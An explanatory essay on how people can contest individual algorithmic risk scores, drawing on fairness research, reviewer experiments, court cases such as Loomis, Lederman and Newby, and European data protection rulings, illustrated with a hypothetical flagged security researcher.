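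Singh and Castillo tested a version of this remedy on 1,881 people released from Catalan prisons in 2019, giving each person the lowest of the 78 models' scores. They compared the results with those of single models that they had not adjusted for fairness between groups. Among people who did not reoffend, the share wrongly classed as likely to reoffend fell from 43% to 28%, or about 200 fewer people. Among those who did reoffend, the share the system missed rose from 17% to 31%, or about 77 more people.

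The trade is worth making if a miss is less than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. A similar trade would be a poor one for a company that counts a miss as nineteen times as bad, though models built for such a low threshold might produce different numbers. Singh and Castillo also attribute some of the policy's success to a gap in their training data, which left out many recently released people who had not reoffended. Choosing the lowest score partly made up for this gap.

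They describe the policy as "a built-in appeal" because it gives people the benefit of the doubt without requiring them to object. They think this suits punitive decisions, where overestimating a person's risk harms that person. The policy requires a fixed number of models, though, because adding models can lower a person's lowest score but never raise it.

Kasey's position may be more common than the 1% suggests, because that figure is a share of the population the data came from. If security professionals are 2% of the company's users, the remaining 1% could include half of them. Agreement about the score also doesn't guarantee agreement about the decision. The company would restrict Mara at a score of 0.055 but not at 0.045, even though the two scores are within 0.01 of each other.

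### What the two sides have to share

Reconciliation assumes that both sides accept the same data, or at least the same way of collecting it. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes a case where agreeing on data could be difficult. Doctors have used three scores to estimate the risk of heart disease and decide who should take aspirin. The scores use similar risk factors, but their developers used different datasets. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used. New data could settle the disagreement only if the doctors agreed on which patients to collect it from.

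Both models also have to predict the same outcome. If A predicts which users the company's staff will ban and B predicts which users are malicious, a test against past bans could make B look wrong only because the staff had banned too many professionals. The two sides therefore have to agree on what counts as malicious, and who decides, before they look at any results.

Finally, the test requires a rival model, which Mara can't train because she has no data on other users. The company probably has several, including earlier versions and models it considered but never used. An overseer could require the company to compare these with the one it deployed, or to give an outside team enough data to build another.

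Chang and colleagues propose extending reconciliation to treatment effects, such as how much a drug would help a particular patient. The fresh data would be harder to get, because checking a region of disagreement would require estimating the drug's average effect there, for instance with a randomised trial.

They also present reconciliation as a solution to the reference class problem, which goes further than Roth and colleagues' guarantee of agreement.

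### Whether disagreement is a reason to reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues treat disagreement between equally well-supported models as a ground for reversal in itself, even without new outcome data. An obvious objection is that someone can build a rival model specifically to contradict the score. Marx and colleagues calculated ambiguity by searching for the most accurate model that would reverse a given defendant's prediction. One such model had the same error rates as the baseline, 32.7% in training and 33.4% in testing, and matched the baseline's predictions for almost everyone else.

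A rival model is trivial to build if it can take any form. Mara could copy the company's model and change only her own score to 0.01, which would hardly affect its overall accuracy. An attacker could do the same. The mere existence of a rival that favours Mara is therefore no evidence about her.

Freiesleben and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only rival models that come from the same selection process as the deployed one, in a random sample drawn independently of the person's data. This excludes a model that someone found by searching for a favourable result, but 40 favourable models in a random sample of 100 would count.

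The company still has a lot of control, because it designs the selection process. Models that differ only in their random seed may give much more similar scores than models that also differ in type or in the facts they use. An overseer could reduce this control by making the company set the process and the number of models before anyone knows whose case they will affect.

Reconciliation deals with the objection differently. If a rival model disagrees with the company's only about Mara, the region of disagreement contains one person, which is too few to test. If the models disagree about 2,000 people, fresh data show which one is wrong, regardless of who built the rival or why. The noise in the shared test results also helps prevent a model from winning by chance.

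Even with a fair sample of models, the case for reversal depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose 60 models give Mara 0.06 and 40 give her 0.04, for an average of 0.052. If that is her probability, and one wrongful restriction counts as a loss of 1, restricting her has an expected loss of 0.948 and leaving her alone has an expected loss of 0.988. Giving her the benefit of the doubt would therefore add only 0.04 to the company's expected loss.

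Now suppose the 60 models give her 0.30 and the other 40 give her 0.01. The split is the same, but the average is 0.184. The expected loss is then about 0.82 if the company restricts her and about 3.5 if it leaves her alone. Reversing the decision because of the disagreement alone would more than quadruple the expected loss, so the company has good reason to investigate her before it decides.

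## Experiments with people who appeal and people who review

If Mara offers a corrected record, a contract or the result of a group test, somebody at the company has to decide whether to accept it. Researchers have run experiments on such disputes with people who appeal, mostly to measure whether the process seems fair to them, and with reviewers, to measure whether they make good decisions.

### Whether an appeal makes a decision seem fairer

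Offering an appeal doesn't reliably improve people's opinion of an automated decision. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) describes a large online experiment on unfavourable content moderation decisions, which compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of the appeal designs made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made people feel more in control.

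Participants' appeals may help explain this. People contested the decision, but they also objected to the goal of moderating content, to automation and to the inconsistency of the whole system. A process that can only reverse one decision doesn't address these broader objections.

An experiment on loans had a more positive result. Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 participants to judge a loan approval process that varied in whether it offered explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the decision. The option to contest made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. They found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. The two experiments' results are compatible, since someone can think a loan procedure is fair without feeling much control over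 a social media platform.

People generally prefer a human reviewer to an algorithmic one. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) suggest that people have this preference because they want a favourable outcome and expect a human to be easier to influence. In their online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives more strongly preferred human review.

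Mara might benefit from a reviewer who is easy to influence, but so would an attacker. Suppose all 10,000 users with a score of 0.10 appeal, and 1,000 of them are attackers. A sympathetic reviewer restores the accounts of 80% of the harmless users and 70% of the attackers. A stricter reviewer restores those of 60% of the harmless users and 10% of the attackers. The sympathetic reviewer grants 7,900 appeals and the stricter one 5,500, so users would probably rate the sympathetic one as fairer.

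But under the company's nineteen-to-one weighting, the sympathetic reviewer ends 7,200 wrongful restrictions and does harm equal to 13,300 of them. The stricter reviewer ends 5,400 and does harm equal to 1,900. At this score, reviewers improve on the company's original decisions only if they restore harmless users at more than about 2.1 times the rate at which they restore attackers.

Fairness ratings can't show whether a reviewer corrects errors. In an invented loan application, there is no fact about whether the applicant would have repaid, so an appeal has no error to correct. Participants also lose no money when the invented loan is refused, and they might care more about winning an appeal if the loan were real.

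### What people want to know before they contest

Interviews give more detail about what people would need, though they can't show how common each need is. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays. Each read a fictional letter in which their city said it had found their home to be an illegal holiday rental and warned of a fine of up to €21,750. The letter mentioned an AI system that estimates the probability that a home is an illegal rental. This system was based on one that Amsterdam had designed but not deployed.

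All the participants first wanted to know why the system had picked them out. The sheet they received listed how much each feature had contributed, such as +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for whether the person who reported them was anonymous. This explanation didn't satisfy them. One participant complained of getting a probability when the city should have given a concrete reason: "Tell me the things I have actually missed."

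The complaint resembles Judge Newman's demand in the Shonubi case for evidence that points to specific conduct. An owner can check that the street code is correct, but can't do much else with it. The owner could far more easily answer a claim that the home was advertised on a particular date.

Participants thought it would be hardest to prove their innocence if they had never rented out the home. This was the only situation where some of them wanted to question the system itself as well as its output. Mara has a similar difficulty, because she has to show that she doesn't intend something. It is easier to respond to a definite rule. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook suspended the account of Lance Brown Eyes, who had a good idea why because the company had a policy on real names.

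Participants who knew little about AI mostly didn't want to know how the system worked, because they weren't sure how it would help them. Those with experience of AI fairness wanted details of the model and how it was developed. Many participants wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, who could ask questions for them and might know of similar cases.

Some participants thought that people wrongly flagged by the system should work together. One participant would not try to discredit the system if they alone had received a letter, but would consider it if others had received one too. This makes sense for the same reasons that pooled complaints are useful.

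Participants also agreed that they shouldn't be responsible for correcting the system's mistakes. One wanted employees to challenge the system's output before sending any letter, and another wanted the city to contact the owner and discuss the reasons before issuing a warning. This would give Mara a chance to explain her work before she lost her account. The company might be reluctant to warn a suspected attacker, but it could delay restrictions only for accounts that pose little immediate danger.

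### Whether people improve on a score

An employee who challenges the system's output must be able to tell when it is wrong. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested a related ability with 554 online workers. Each worker read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested if released before trial. Some workers also saw a risk score, but their predictions were still less accurate than the score alone.

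Green and Chen ran a larger experiment for *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, in which 1,156 people made predictions about defendants and 732 predicted whether borrowers would default. Each participant judged 40 cases under one of six conditions and earned more for accurate predictions. Results for four of the conditions and for the score alone appear below as average squared errors, so lower is better.

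| Condition | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.250 | 0.243 |
| Score shown | 0.226 | 0.198 |
| Own prediction first, then score shown and prediction revised | 0.218 | 0.187 |
| Score shown, and outcome revealed after each prediction | 0.249 | 0.221 |
| Score alone, with no human | 0.197 | 0.177 |

One of the other two conditions filled in the score as the default answer, and the other explained which features had raised or lowered it. Both did better than showing no score, but neither differed significantly from simply showing the score.

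Making a prediction first helped a little. Participants who did this became better at the task even before they saw the score for a case, apparently because they had learned from the scores for earlier cases. Mara's company could copy this by having a reviewer read her file and write down an estimate before seeing the 0.10. The reviewer would need a finer scale than the participants had, because they answered in steps of 10 percentage points and her threshold is 5%.

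Revealing the outcomes made people's predictions worse. After the first outcome, participants predicted 0% and 100% more often, even though a defendant's return to court, for example, doesn't show that 0% was the right prediction. Among participants judging defendants, the share of predictions that matched the score fell from 43% on the first case to an average of 26% on the rest.

Reviewers at Mara's company could make the same mistake if they learned only how individual cases had turned out. It would be more useful to tell them that, say, 12 of the last 200 accounts they restored belonged to attackers.

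Green and Chen also tested whether people relied on the score more when it was more accurate. They tested this separately for each of the five conditions that included a score, in both settings, which made ten tests. People relied more on better predictions in one test and less in three, and the other six showed no significant relationship. Green and Chen conclude that people are unlikely to recognise a risk score's errors and discount them.

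That conclusion seems too strong for reviewers in general. The tests measured the score's accuracy in each case against the outcome. A score of 30% has a squared error of 0.49 if the defendant misses court and 0.09 if he doesn't, so even a perfectly calibrated score of 30% looks inaccurate in three cases out of ten. To rely on it less in those cases, participants would have had to guess which defendants would miss court. But they saw only the facts that the model used, plus each defendant's race and gender, so they couldn't have discovered an unusual fact like Professor Glotz's broken leg.

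The experiment is better evidence that people with no extra information should usually leave a score alone, because errors tended to be lower in the conditions where participants matched the score more often.

Human discretion also didn't benefit everyone equally. In the first experiment, a score higher than people's own estimates raised their predictions about 26% more for black defendants than for white ones. In the second, participants who were only shown the score tended to predict above it for black defendants and below it for white ones, with a gap of 2.3 percentage points. Making a prediction first reduced the gap to 0.6 points. Reviewers who are allowed to depart from a score can therefore add their own errors, and Mara's chances might depend on whether she fits the reviewer's idea of a security researcher.

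### A trial at real bail hearings

Judges have more training than online workers and usually know more about each case. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a person's first hearing, the judge chose between release without a deposit and cash bail. The researchers randomly varied whether the judge received the tool's assessment.

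The assessment did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. But the researchers estimated that the tool alone would have made less accurate decisions than the judge. In Green and Chen's experiments, the score alone did better than people. The judge's additional information may explain the difference. The estimate is less direct than the comparison between hearings with and without the assessment, because the tool never made the decision alone in the trial.

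### When a fault produced the wrong scores

The Dane County trial measured accuracy over many cases, but it didn't introduce known errors to see whether the judge would notice them. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to such a test. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the county's child welfare hotline, where workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate.

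In August 2016, the county began showing workers a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chances that a child would be placed outside the home or that someone would report the family again. If the placement score was 18 or higher, the system marked the report for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

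Workers didn't always follow the tool. They investigated 66% of the reports marked as mandatory, and 57% of those marked this way by mistake. Some of the wrongly marked families may have had correct scores just below 18, so workers might have investigated many of them anyway.

The workers were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the others. The outcomes support their judgment, since more than half of the investigated families with scores that were too low later received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in the same range.

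When scores were too high, such a difference was clear only among the highest scores. This is less encouraging for Mara, who says her score is too high. Workers may have been more afraid of missing a child in danger than of investigating a family needlessly, and a company that weighs missed attackers so heavily could encourage the same caution. But people don't always err in this direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of mistaken sentencing recommendations in Maryland, where judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high and were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences.

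Unlike Green and Chen's participants, the hotline workers knew what the caller had said and could look up the county's records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this probably helped, but couldn't test each factor separately. Workers hired after the tool arrived might rely on it more.

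The study also counts a score as wrong only if it differs from what the model would have produced with the right inputs, so the workers' decisions don't show whether they could detect mistakes in the model itself. Some scores also differed because information about a family had changed since the call, for example if investigators now suspected a different adult.

The closest equivalent in Mara's case is the batch of requests wrongly recorded as hers in the company's log. A reviewer who can open the original log might notice that the requests came from another computer. A reviewer who sees only the score and a summary of the same faulty data has little chance of noticing, however carefully they read.

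### How an overseer could test the reviewers

The participants, judges and hotline workers in these studies were all making a first decision. Mara's reviewer would decide whether to reverse an earlier decision, possibly a colleague's, after reading her argument against it. This could make the reviewer more careful or more defensive, and the experiments don't show which.

An overseer could find out by testing the company's own reviewers. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that it would be unethical to run a randomised trial with wrong scores on real reports of child abuse. The company could avoid this problem by using closed cases, where no account is at stake. Suppose it takes 400 appeals from security professionals it has since found harmless. The reviewers see a score of 0.06 on a random half of the files and 0.30 on the others, with the same kinds of evidence in both halves.

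If the reviewers restore 85% of the accounts in the first half and 45% in the second, the higher score has led them to reject about 80 more harmless people. Giving the score some weight may be reasonable, since the reviewers don't know it is false. But a difference this large would show that an appellant with good evidence can lose because of the score she is contesting.

The test should also include appeals from known attackers, because a reviewer who restored every account would otherwise get a perfect result. The overseer could then repeat the test with reviewers who write down their own estimate before they see the score, and check whether they restore more harmless users without restoring more attackers.

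## Court cases over a single score

If the company's reviewers reject Mara's appeal, she might go to court. Judges usually ask whether the body that used the score followed a fair procedure and had a reasonable basis for its decision. They rarely try to work out what the score should have been. Two of the disputes below involve teacher ratings, which aren't probabilities, but the teachers had the same difficulty proving a number wrong.

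### Secrecy and group data in Loomis

Prosecutors in Wisconsin said that Eric Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him had a COMPAS report that rated his risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending, each on a scale from one to ten. All three scores were high. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

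Loomis argued that using the scores violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. His first objection was that he couldn't check whether his scores were accurate, because Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated its formula as a trade secret. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), writing for the state's supreme court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, answered that he could at least check the information used to produce them. His COMPAS report listed 21 questions and their answers, including that he had 12 earlier arrests. He could correct any mistakes and argue that other facts made the scores misleading.

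That lets a defendant challenge the data and bring up what the tool left out, but not check the calculation. If the formula gave arrests twice the weight they deserved, Loomis could confirm all 21 answers without discovering the error.

His second ground, similar to Judge Newman's objection in the Shonubi case, was that the scores described a group and not him. Bradley largely accepted that description, writing that the scores could identify groups of high-risk offenders but "not a particular high-risk individual". A sentence based on the score alone might therefore be unconstitutional, but a judge could consider the score along with facts about the defendant. The state's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with such scores in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the tool doesn't take into account.

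Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. The court held that this made the scores more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women.

The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely live in the community under supervision. Any report that includes COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

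- the developer has kept the formula secret;
- the scores are based on group data;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has completed a study of its accuracy in Wisconsin;
- the developer designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads these warnings still doesn't know how much to adjust a score, such as whether to treat an 8 as a 7 or a 4. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court had not understood COMPAS well. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, and the court had refused a brief from Northpointe.

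Loomis's sentence did not change. The sentencing judge said it would have been the same without the scores, and the supreme court accepted this. That may be true, given Loomis's record, but the judge said it only after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and people may not know how much a number influenced them. In Green and Chen's experiments, seeing a risk score changed people's predictions.

### An error on the form

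In 2016, a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had an almost perfect record of rehabilitation but a high COMPAS score in his file. He disputed one answer on the COMPAS form, having found that the person who filled it in had wrongly answered a question about disciplinary problems in prison. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler drew attention to the case in 2017.

This should have been the easiest kind of error to prove, because Rodríguez could compare the form with his prison record. He made the check that Bradley wrote a defendant can make, and he found a mistake. But the formula was secret, so he couldn't show the board how much the mistake had raised his score. He got parole in 2017, but no one in the dispute tested whether COMPAS predicts well.

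Mara would have the same problem with the batch of requests that someone else sent, because removing it from her record helps her only if her score then falls below the threshold. The company can check this by rerunning the system on the corrected record, without revealing how the system works. A parole board could also ask for a rerun.

### Tools that nobody had checked for Indigenous prisoners

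Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and was serving a long sentence in a federal prison. The prison service assessed him with five tools that measured psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. He objected that nobody had shown that the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. York University's *Ewert v Canada* (2018) explains that a high-risk label can lead to segregation and a lower chance of parole, while low-risk prisoners have better access to rehabilitation programmes.

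Canadian law requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure its information about prisoners is accurate. In 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled seven to two that the service had broken this law. The court's *Case in Brief* (2018) states that the authorities must show that such tools are effective for Indigenous prisoners. Ewert therefore didn't have to prove that the tools exaggerated his risk, and the court didn't find that they did.

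He got a declaration that the service had acted unlawfully, but the declaration did not give him new scores or release him. The litigation had taken eighteen years, according to *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*, by the lawyer Amy Matychuk. A study of the tools could also have gone against him by finding them accurate for Indigenous prisoners.

Loomis had pointed to a similar gap, since no one had finished testing COMPAS on people in Wisconsin. The court in his case required a warning about the gap, while the court in Ewert's case found a breach of the law. The main difference was that Ewert could rely on a statute that made the prison service responsible for accuracy.

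To show that only 2% of professionals with her score are malicious, Mara would need the outcomes of hundreds of other users. A duty like the Canadian one would help her a great deal, because she would only have to point out that the company had never checked that rate.

### A rating that fell from 14 to 1

New York State used to rate teachers on a 20-point scale by comparing their pupils' progress in tests with that of similar pupils elsewhere in the state. Sheri Lederman, who taught fourth grade on Long Island, got 14 points for the 2012–13 school year and a rating of "effective". The next year she got 1 point and was rated "ineffective".

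Her pupils had done about equally well in both years. In the first, 69% met the state's standard in English and 69% in maths. In the second, 61% met it in English and 72% in maths. The state average was about 31%.

State officials replied that Lederman was confusing achievement with growth. Her pupils had high marks, but 26 of the 32 had done less well than similar pupils. The officials also compared her with the 100 teachers whose pupils had the most similar earlier marks, and only 3 of those teachers had been rated ineffective.

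Strong classes had little room to improve, although the complaint that the system automatically failed their teachers was wrong. One of Lederman's pupils had scored in the top percentile in maths the year before. The model predicted 399 for this pupil, who scored 377 with 64 correct answers and 2 incorrect ones. Lederman received 27 out of 100 for that pupil's growth.

In the 2016 case *In the Matter of the Application of Sheri G. Lederman*, Justice Roger McDonough ruled that Lederman's score was arbitrary and capricious, a legal term for a decision without a sound basis in reason or the facts. He found convincing evidence that the model was biased against teachers whose pupils were very strong or very weak, and the state had not explained why her score fell from 14 to 1. Her class was also small, which made her score less reliable.

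The reason McDonough considered most telling was that the state had decided in advance to rate 7% of teachers ineffective, even if every teacher in New York improved and their pupils did well. Mara's company would have the same problem if it restricted the 1% of users with the highest scores every month. In a month with hardly any attackers, almost everyone it restricted would be harmless.

If Lederman taught about equally well in both years, the fall from 14 to 1 means that at least one of the scores was badly wrong, but it doesn't show which. The following year's score was much closer to 14, which suggests that the 1 was the mistake. Mara could argue similarly if the company scored her every month and her score jumped from 0.02 to 0.10 and back while her work stayed the same.

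McDonough cancelled Lederman's score and rating but did not say what score she deserved. He declined to rule on the system as a whole because the state had already imposed a four-year suspension on the use of these scores and set up an appeal procedure, which had not been available to Lederman. Education Week (2016) reported that this was apparently the first time a court had sided with a teacher in a dispute over such methods.

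### Scores that teachers could not recompute

Houston's school district also rated teachers by their pupils' progress, using software from the company SAS. For each teacher, the software compared the growth in pupils' test scores with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest category. The district said it aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

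The teachers' union sued in 2014. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered whether teachers had a fair chance to challenge their scores. SAS kept its formula secret even from the district. The district admitted that it didn't check the scores and that teachers could not reproduce them. The union's expert couldn't reproduce them either, despite having seen much more of the code than any teacher could.

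Mistakes were also hard to correct. The district told teachers that changing one teacher's data would require paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's scores. Judge Stephen Smith concluded that a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind all the other scores.

Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs after drug tests. The laboratory's samples had been destroyed, so the controllers could question its director but could not have them retested. An appeal court had ruled this unfair. Smith found that Houston's teachers likewise had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores, and refused to dismiss this part of their case. On Smith's reasoning, SAS could keep its formula secret, but the district could not then use the scores to dismiss teachers.

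Even a correctly calculated score can be a poor measure of teaching. The teachers argued that the scores were biased and unstable, but they lost because the constitutional test requires only some rational connection between a policy and its purpose. One of the union's experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. Smith ruled that governments may use "blunt tools", and he also rejected claims that the system was too vague and that it denied teachers equal protection.

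Smith cited a Tennessee ruling that made a questionable statistical argument. The judge reasoned that a 68% confidence level must be good enough because a civil claim needs to be only 51% likely. But a 68% confidence level isn't the probability that a teacher with a low rating is really below average. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 16% of exactly average teachers would score below −1 by chance, and about 2% would score below −2. If every teacher were average, all the low ratings would be wrong, and the confidence level would still be 68%.

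The two sides settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement effectively ended the use of the scores to dismiss teachers in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

The secrecy argument did better in Houston than in Wisconsin partly because the scores mattered more in Houston. The district argued, as the state had in Loomis's case, that the score was only one factor. Smith didn't believe this, because the district had goals for removing teachers with low scores. Mara's company would find it even harder to make this argument, because it restricts every account that scores above 0.05. If a company claims that its staff use their own judgment, an overseer can check how often they depart from the score.

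### What an AI detector's percentage means

Universities have used detection software to accuse students of submitting essays written by AI. The software looks for wording patterns more typical of AI than of people. A score of 100% from Turnitin, a widely used detector, means that the software classified all the text it assessed as AI-written, not that the student is certain to have cheated. Some other detectors report a figure that their makers describe as the chance that AI wrote the text.

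In either case, the probability that AI wrote a flagged essay also depends on how often the detector flags honest work and on how many students use AI. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and the detector flags 80 of those 100 and 9 (1%) of the 900 honest essays. About 90% of the flagged essays are then AI-written. But if AI wrote only 10 of the 1,000 essays, the same detector would flag 8 of them and about 10 honest ones, so fewer than half of the flagged essays would be AI-written.

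The rate of false alarms can also vary between groups of students. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuit Myths*, a blog post by a company that sells essay checks to students, notes that Turnitin reports a rate below 1%. It also cites a Stanford study in which other detectors flagged 61% of essays by non-native English speakers. At that rate, the detector in the first example would flag 549 honest essays along with the 80 AI-written ones, and only 13% of its flags would be right. The two rates come from different tools, so they don't show how often Turnitin wrongly flags non-native speakers, but an overall rate can't settle whether a flag on one student's essay is right.

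### Two students accused of using AI

Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay in November 2024 after getting help from a tutor. Turnitin scored it 100%. His professor reported him for using AI, and the university ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. Newby denied using AI. His parents had run the essay through two other detectors, and both gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written.

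The contradiction between the detectors is weaker evidence than it looks, because the family chose two of them. But it was certainly a reason to look more closely.

In January 2026, Justice Randy Sue Marber found in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* that the university official in charge had not considered the other results. The same official had made the original decision and then rejected Newby's appeal. The university had also not let Newby bring an adviser, although its rules gave students this right. After the decision, the professor had emailed Newby, encouraging him to appeal and to repeat that AI had not written the essay. Marber held that this email undermined the accusation and that the decision was "without valid basis and devoid of reason".

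Adelphi had to clear Newby's record. Marber's opinion contains no finding that he did not use AI, although CBS News, in *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*, reported that the court had made one. The opinion also contains no assessment of Turnitin's accuracy. According to Newsday, the university had defended Turnitin as reliable and said the professor also considered the essay's content.

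Haishan Yang, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, lost a similar dispute with more at stake. The university expelled him for using AI in an August 2024 exam, and the state's court of appeals upheld the expulsion in February 2026. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that Yang objected to the use of an AI-probability score, among other evidence. But the university's hearing panel had relied on the graders' judgment rather than AI detection. It accepted their view that the answers looked AI-written, and pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistencies in Yang's testimony.

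Yang also had a much fuller procedure than Newby, with months of notice, an advocate and a formal hearing where he could cross-examine witnesses. A federal court had already dismissed a separate case claiming that the university had denied him due process.

The ruling doesn't show that the graders can reliably recognise AI writing. They have an error rate too, even if nobody has measured it. One grader had given the exam questions to an AI program and found its answers comparable to Yang's. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely other students' answers resembled the program's, since most honest answers to a standard question may look much the same.

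### Which grounds succeeded

None of these courts found that an individual probability was false. McDonough came closest when he cancelled Lederman's score, but that score rated her past work rather than estimating a probability. The courts could decide each case without knowing the right number because they were judging how officials had used a score and whether the officials could justify it.

Objections to the procedure generally did better than objections to the model. The court let the Houston teachers pursue their claim that they had no way to check their scores, but not their claim that the scores were irrational. Newby won because the university ignored his evidence and gave him no real appeal. Some procedural objections also failed. Loomis lost because the court decided that seeing his answers was enough, and Yang lost after a full hearing.

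Lederman and the Houston teachers made similar criticisms of similar models, with opposite results. One reason is that McDonough had to decide only whether one score had a sound basis, and the state had failed to answer Lederman's experts on several points. The Houston teachers attacked the whole system under a test that almost any rational policy passes. A single score may therefore be easier to overturn in court than the model behind it. Statistically, the model is easier to challenge, because data can refute its scores for a group but not for one person.

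### Who gets to court

These cases are weak evidence of how often such challenges succeed. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) notes that American courts have historically been reluctant to overturn schools' decisions on academic integrity. The people who won usually had a lot of help. Lederman's husband was her lawyer, and seven experts gave evidence for her. The Houston teachers had a union with more than 6,100 members, and Newby's parents hired a law firm. Someone with an equally bad score but no such help would probably never sue. Other disputes settle before a judge rules, and these could include some of the strongest challenges.

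Most of the successful arguments also depended on law that may not apply to Mara. The American constitutional right to due process restricts public bodies, and Ewert relied on a statute about prisons. European courts have ruled on credit scores under data protection law, which also covers private companies.

Newby's case is closer to Mara's, because Adelphi is a private university and the court held it to its own written rules. New York courts have a special procedure for reviewing such decisions, and they might not treat a software company the same way. But if Mara's contract with the company promises a review by someone new, she may be able to enforce that promise without proving anything about her probability.

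## Legal rights to explanation, correction and human review

If Mara has no rights under her contract, she may have some under a statute. European data protection law already gives people rights against some automated decisions, and Colorado and California law will too from 1 January 2027. Someone can generally ask for an explanation, then correct the data, then ask for a human to reconsider, but none of these laws gives them a right to a correct probability.

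### Access and contestation under European law

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions about them, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if the person explicitly consents or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can contest the decision, give their point of view and demand that a human intervene. The regulation doesn't specify what evidence is enough for a challenge to succeed.

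Mara would have to show that losing her account affects her significantly, which is easier for a professional than for a hobbyist. The company might reply that the decision wasn't solely automated because an employee approved it.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and supplies it to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA answered only in general terms and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Without that ruling, the woman might not have got an explanation from anyone, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her.

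The ruling suggests that a decision still falls under Article 22 when the employee reviewing the system's proposed restrictions approves nearly all of them. It applies here only by analogy, because the case concerned a score that one organisation passed to another. Stewart (2026) also points out in *Beyond Explanation* that the court did not address whether people may test the system that scored them.

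### What the company has to explain

In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on how much an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria that her credit standing was too low. An Austrian court had decided, in a final ruling, that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to explain the assessment properly. She still had no explanation, and the court responsible for enforcing that ruling asked the Court of Justice what the firm had to tell her.

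*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarizes the court's judgment on what a firm must explain to a person whose credit it has assessed automatically. The firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result.

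Dun & Bradstreet could not refuse access merely by calling the information a trade secret. An organisation that claims this must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the person's interests against the organisation's and decides how much that person may see. The ruling also bars national laws that generally deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Eric Loomis had no comparable procedure in Wisconsin, where the formula behind his score stayed secret.

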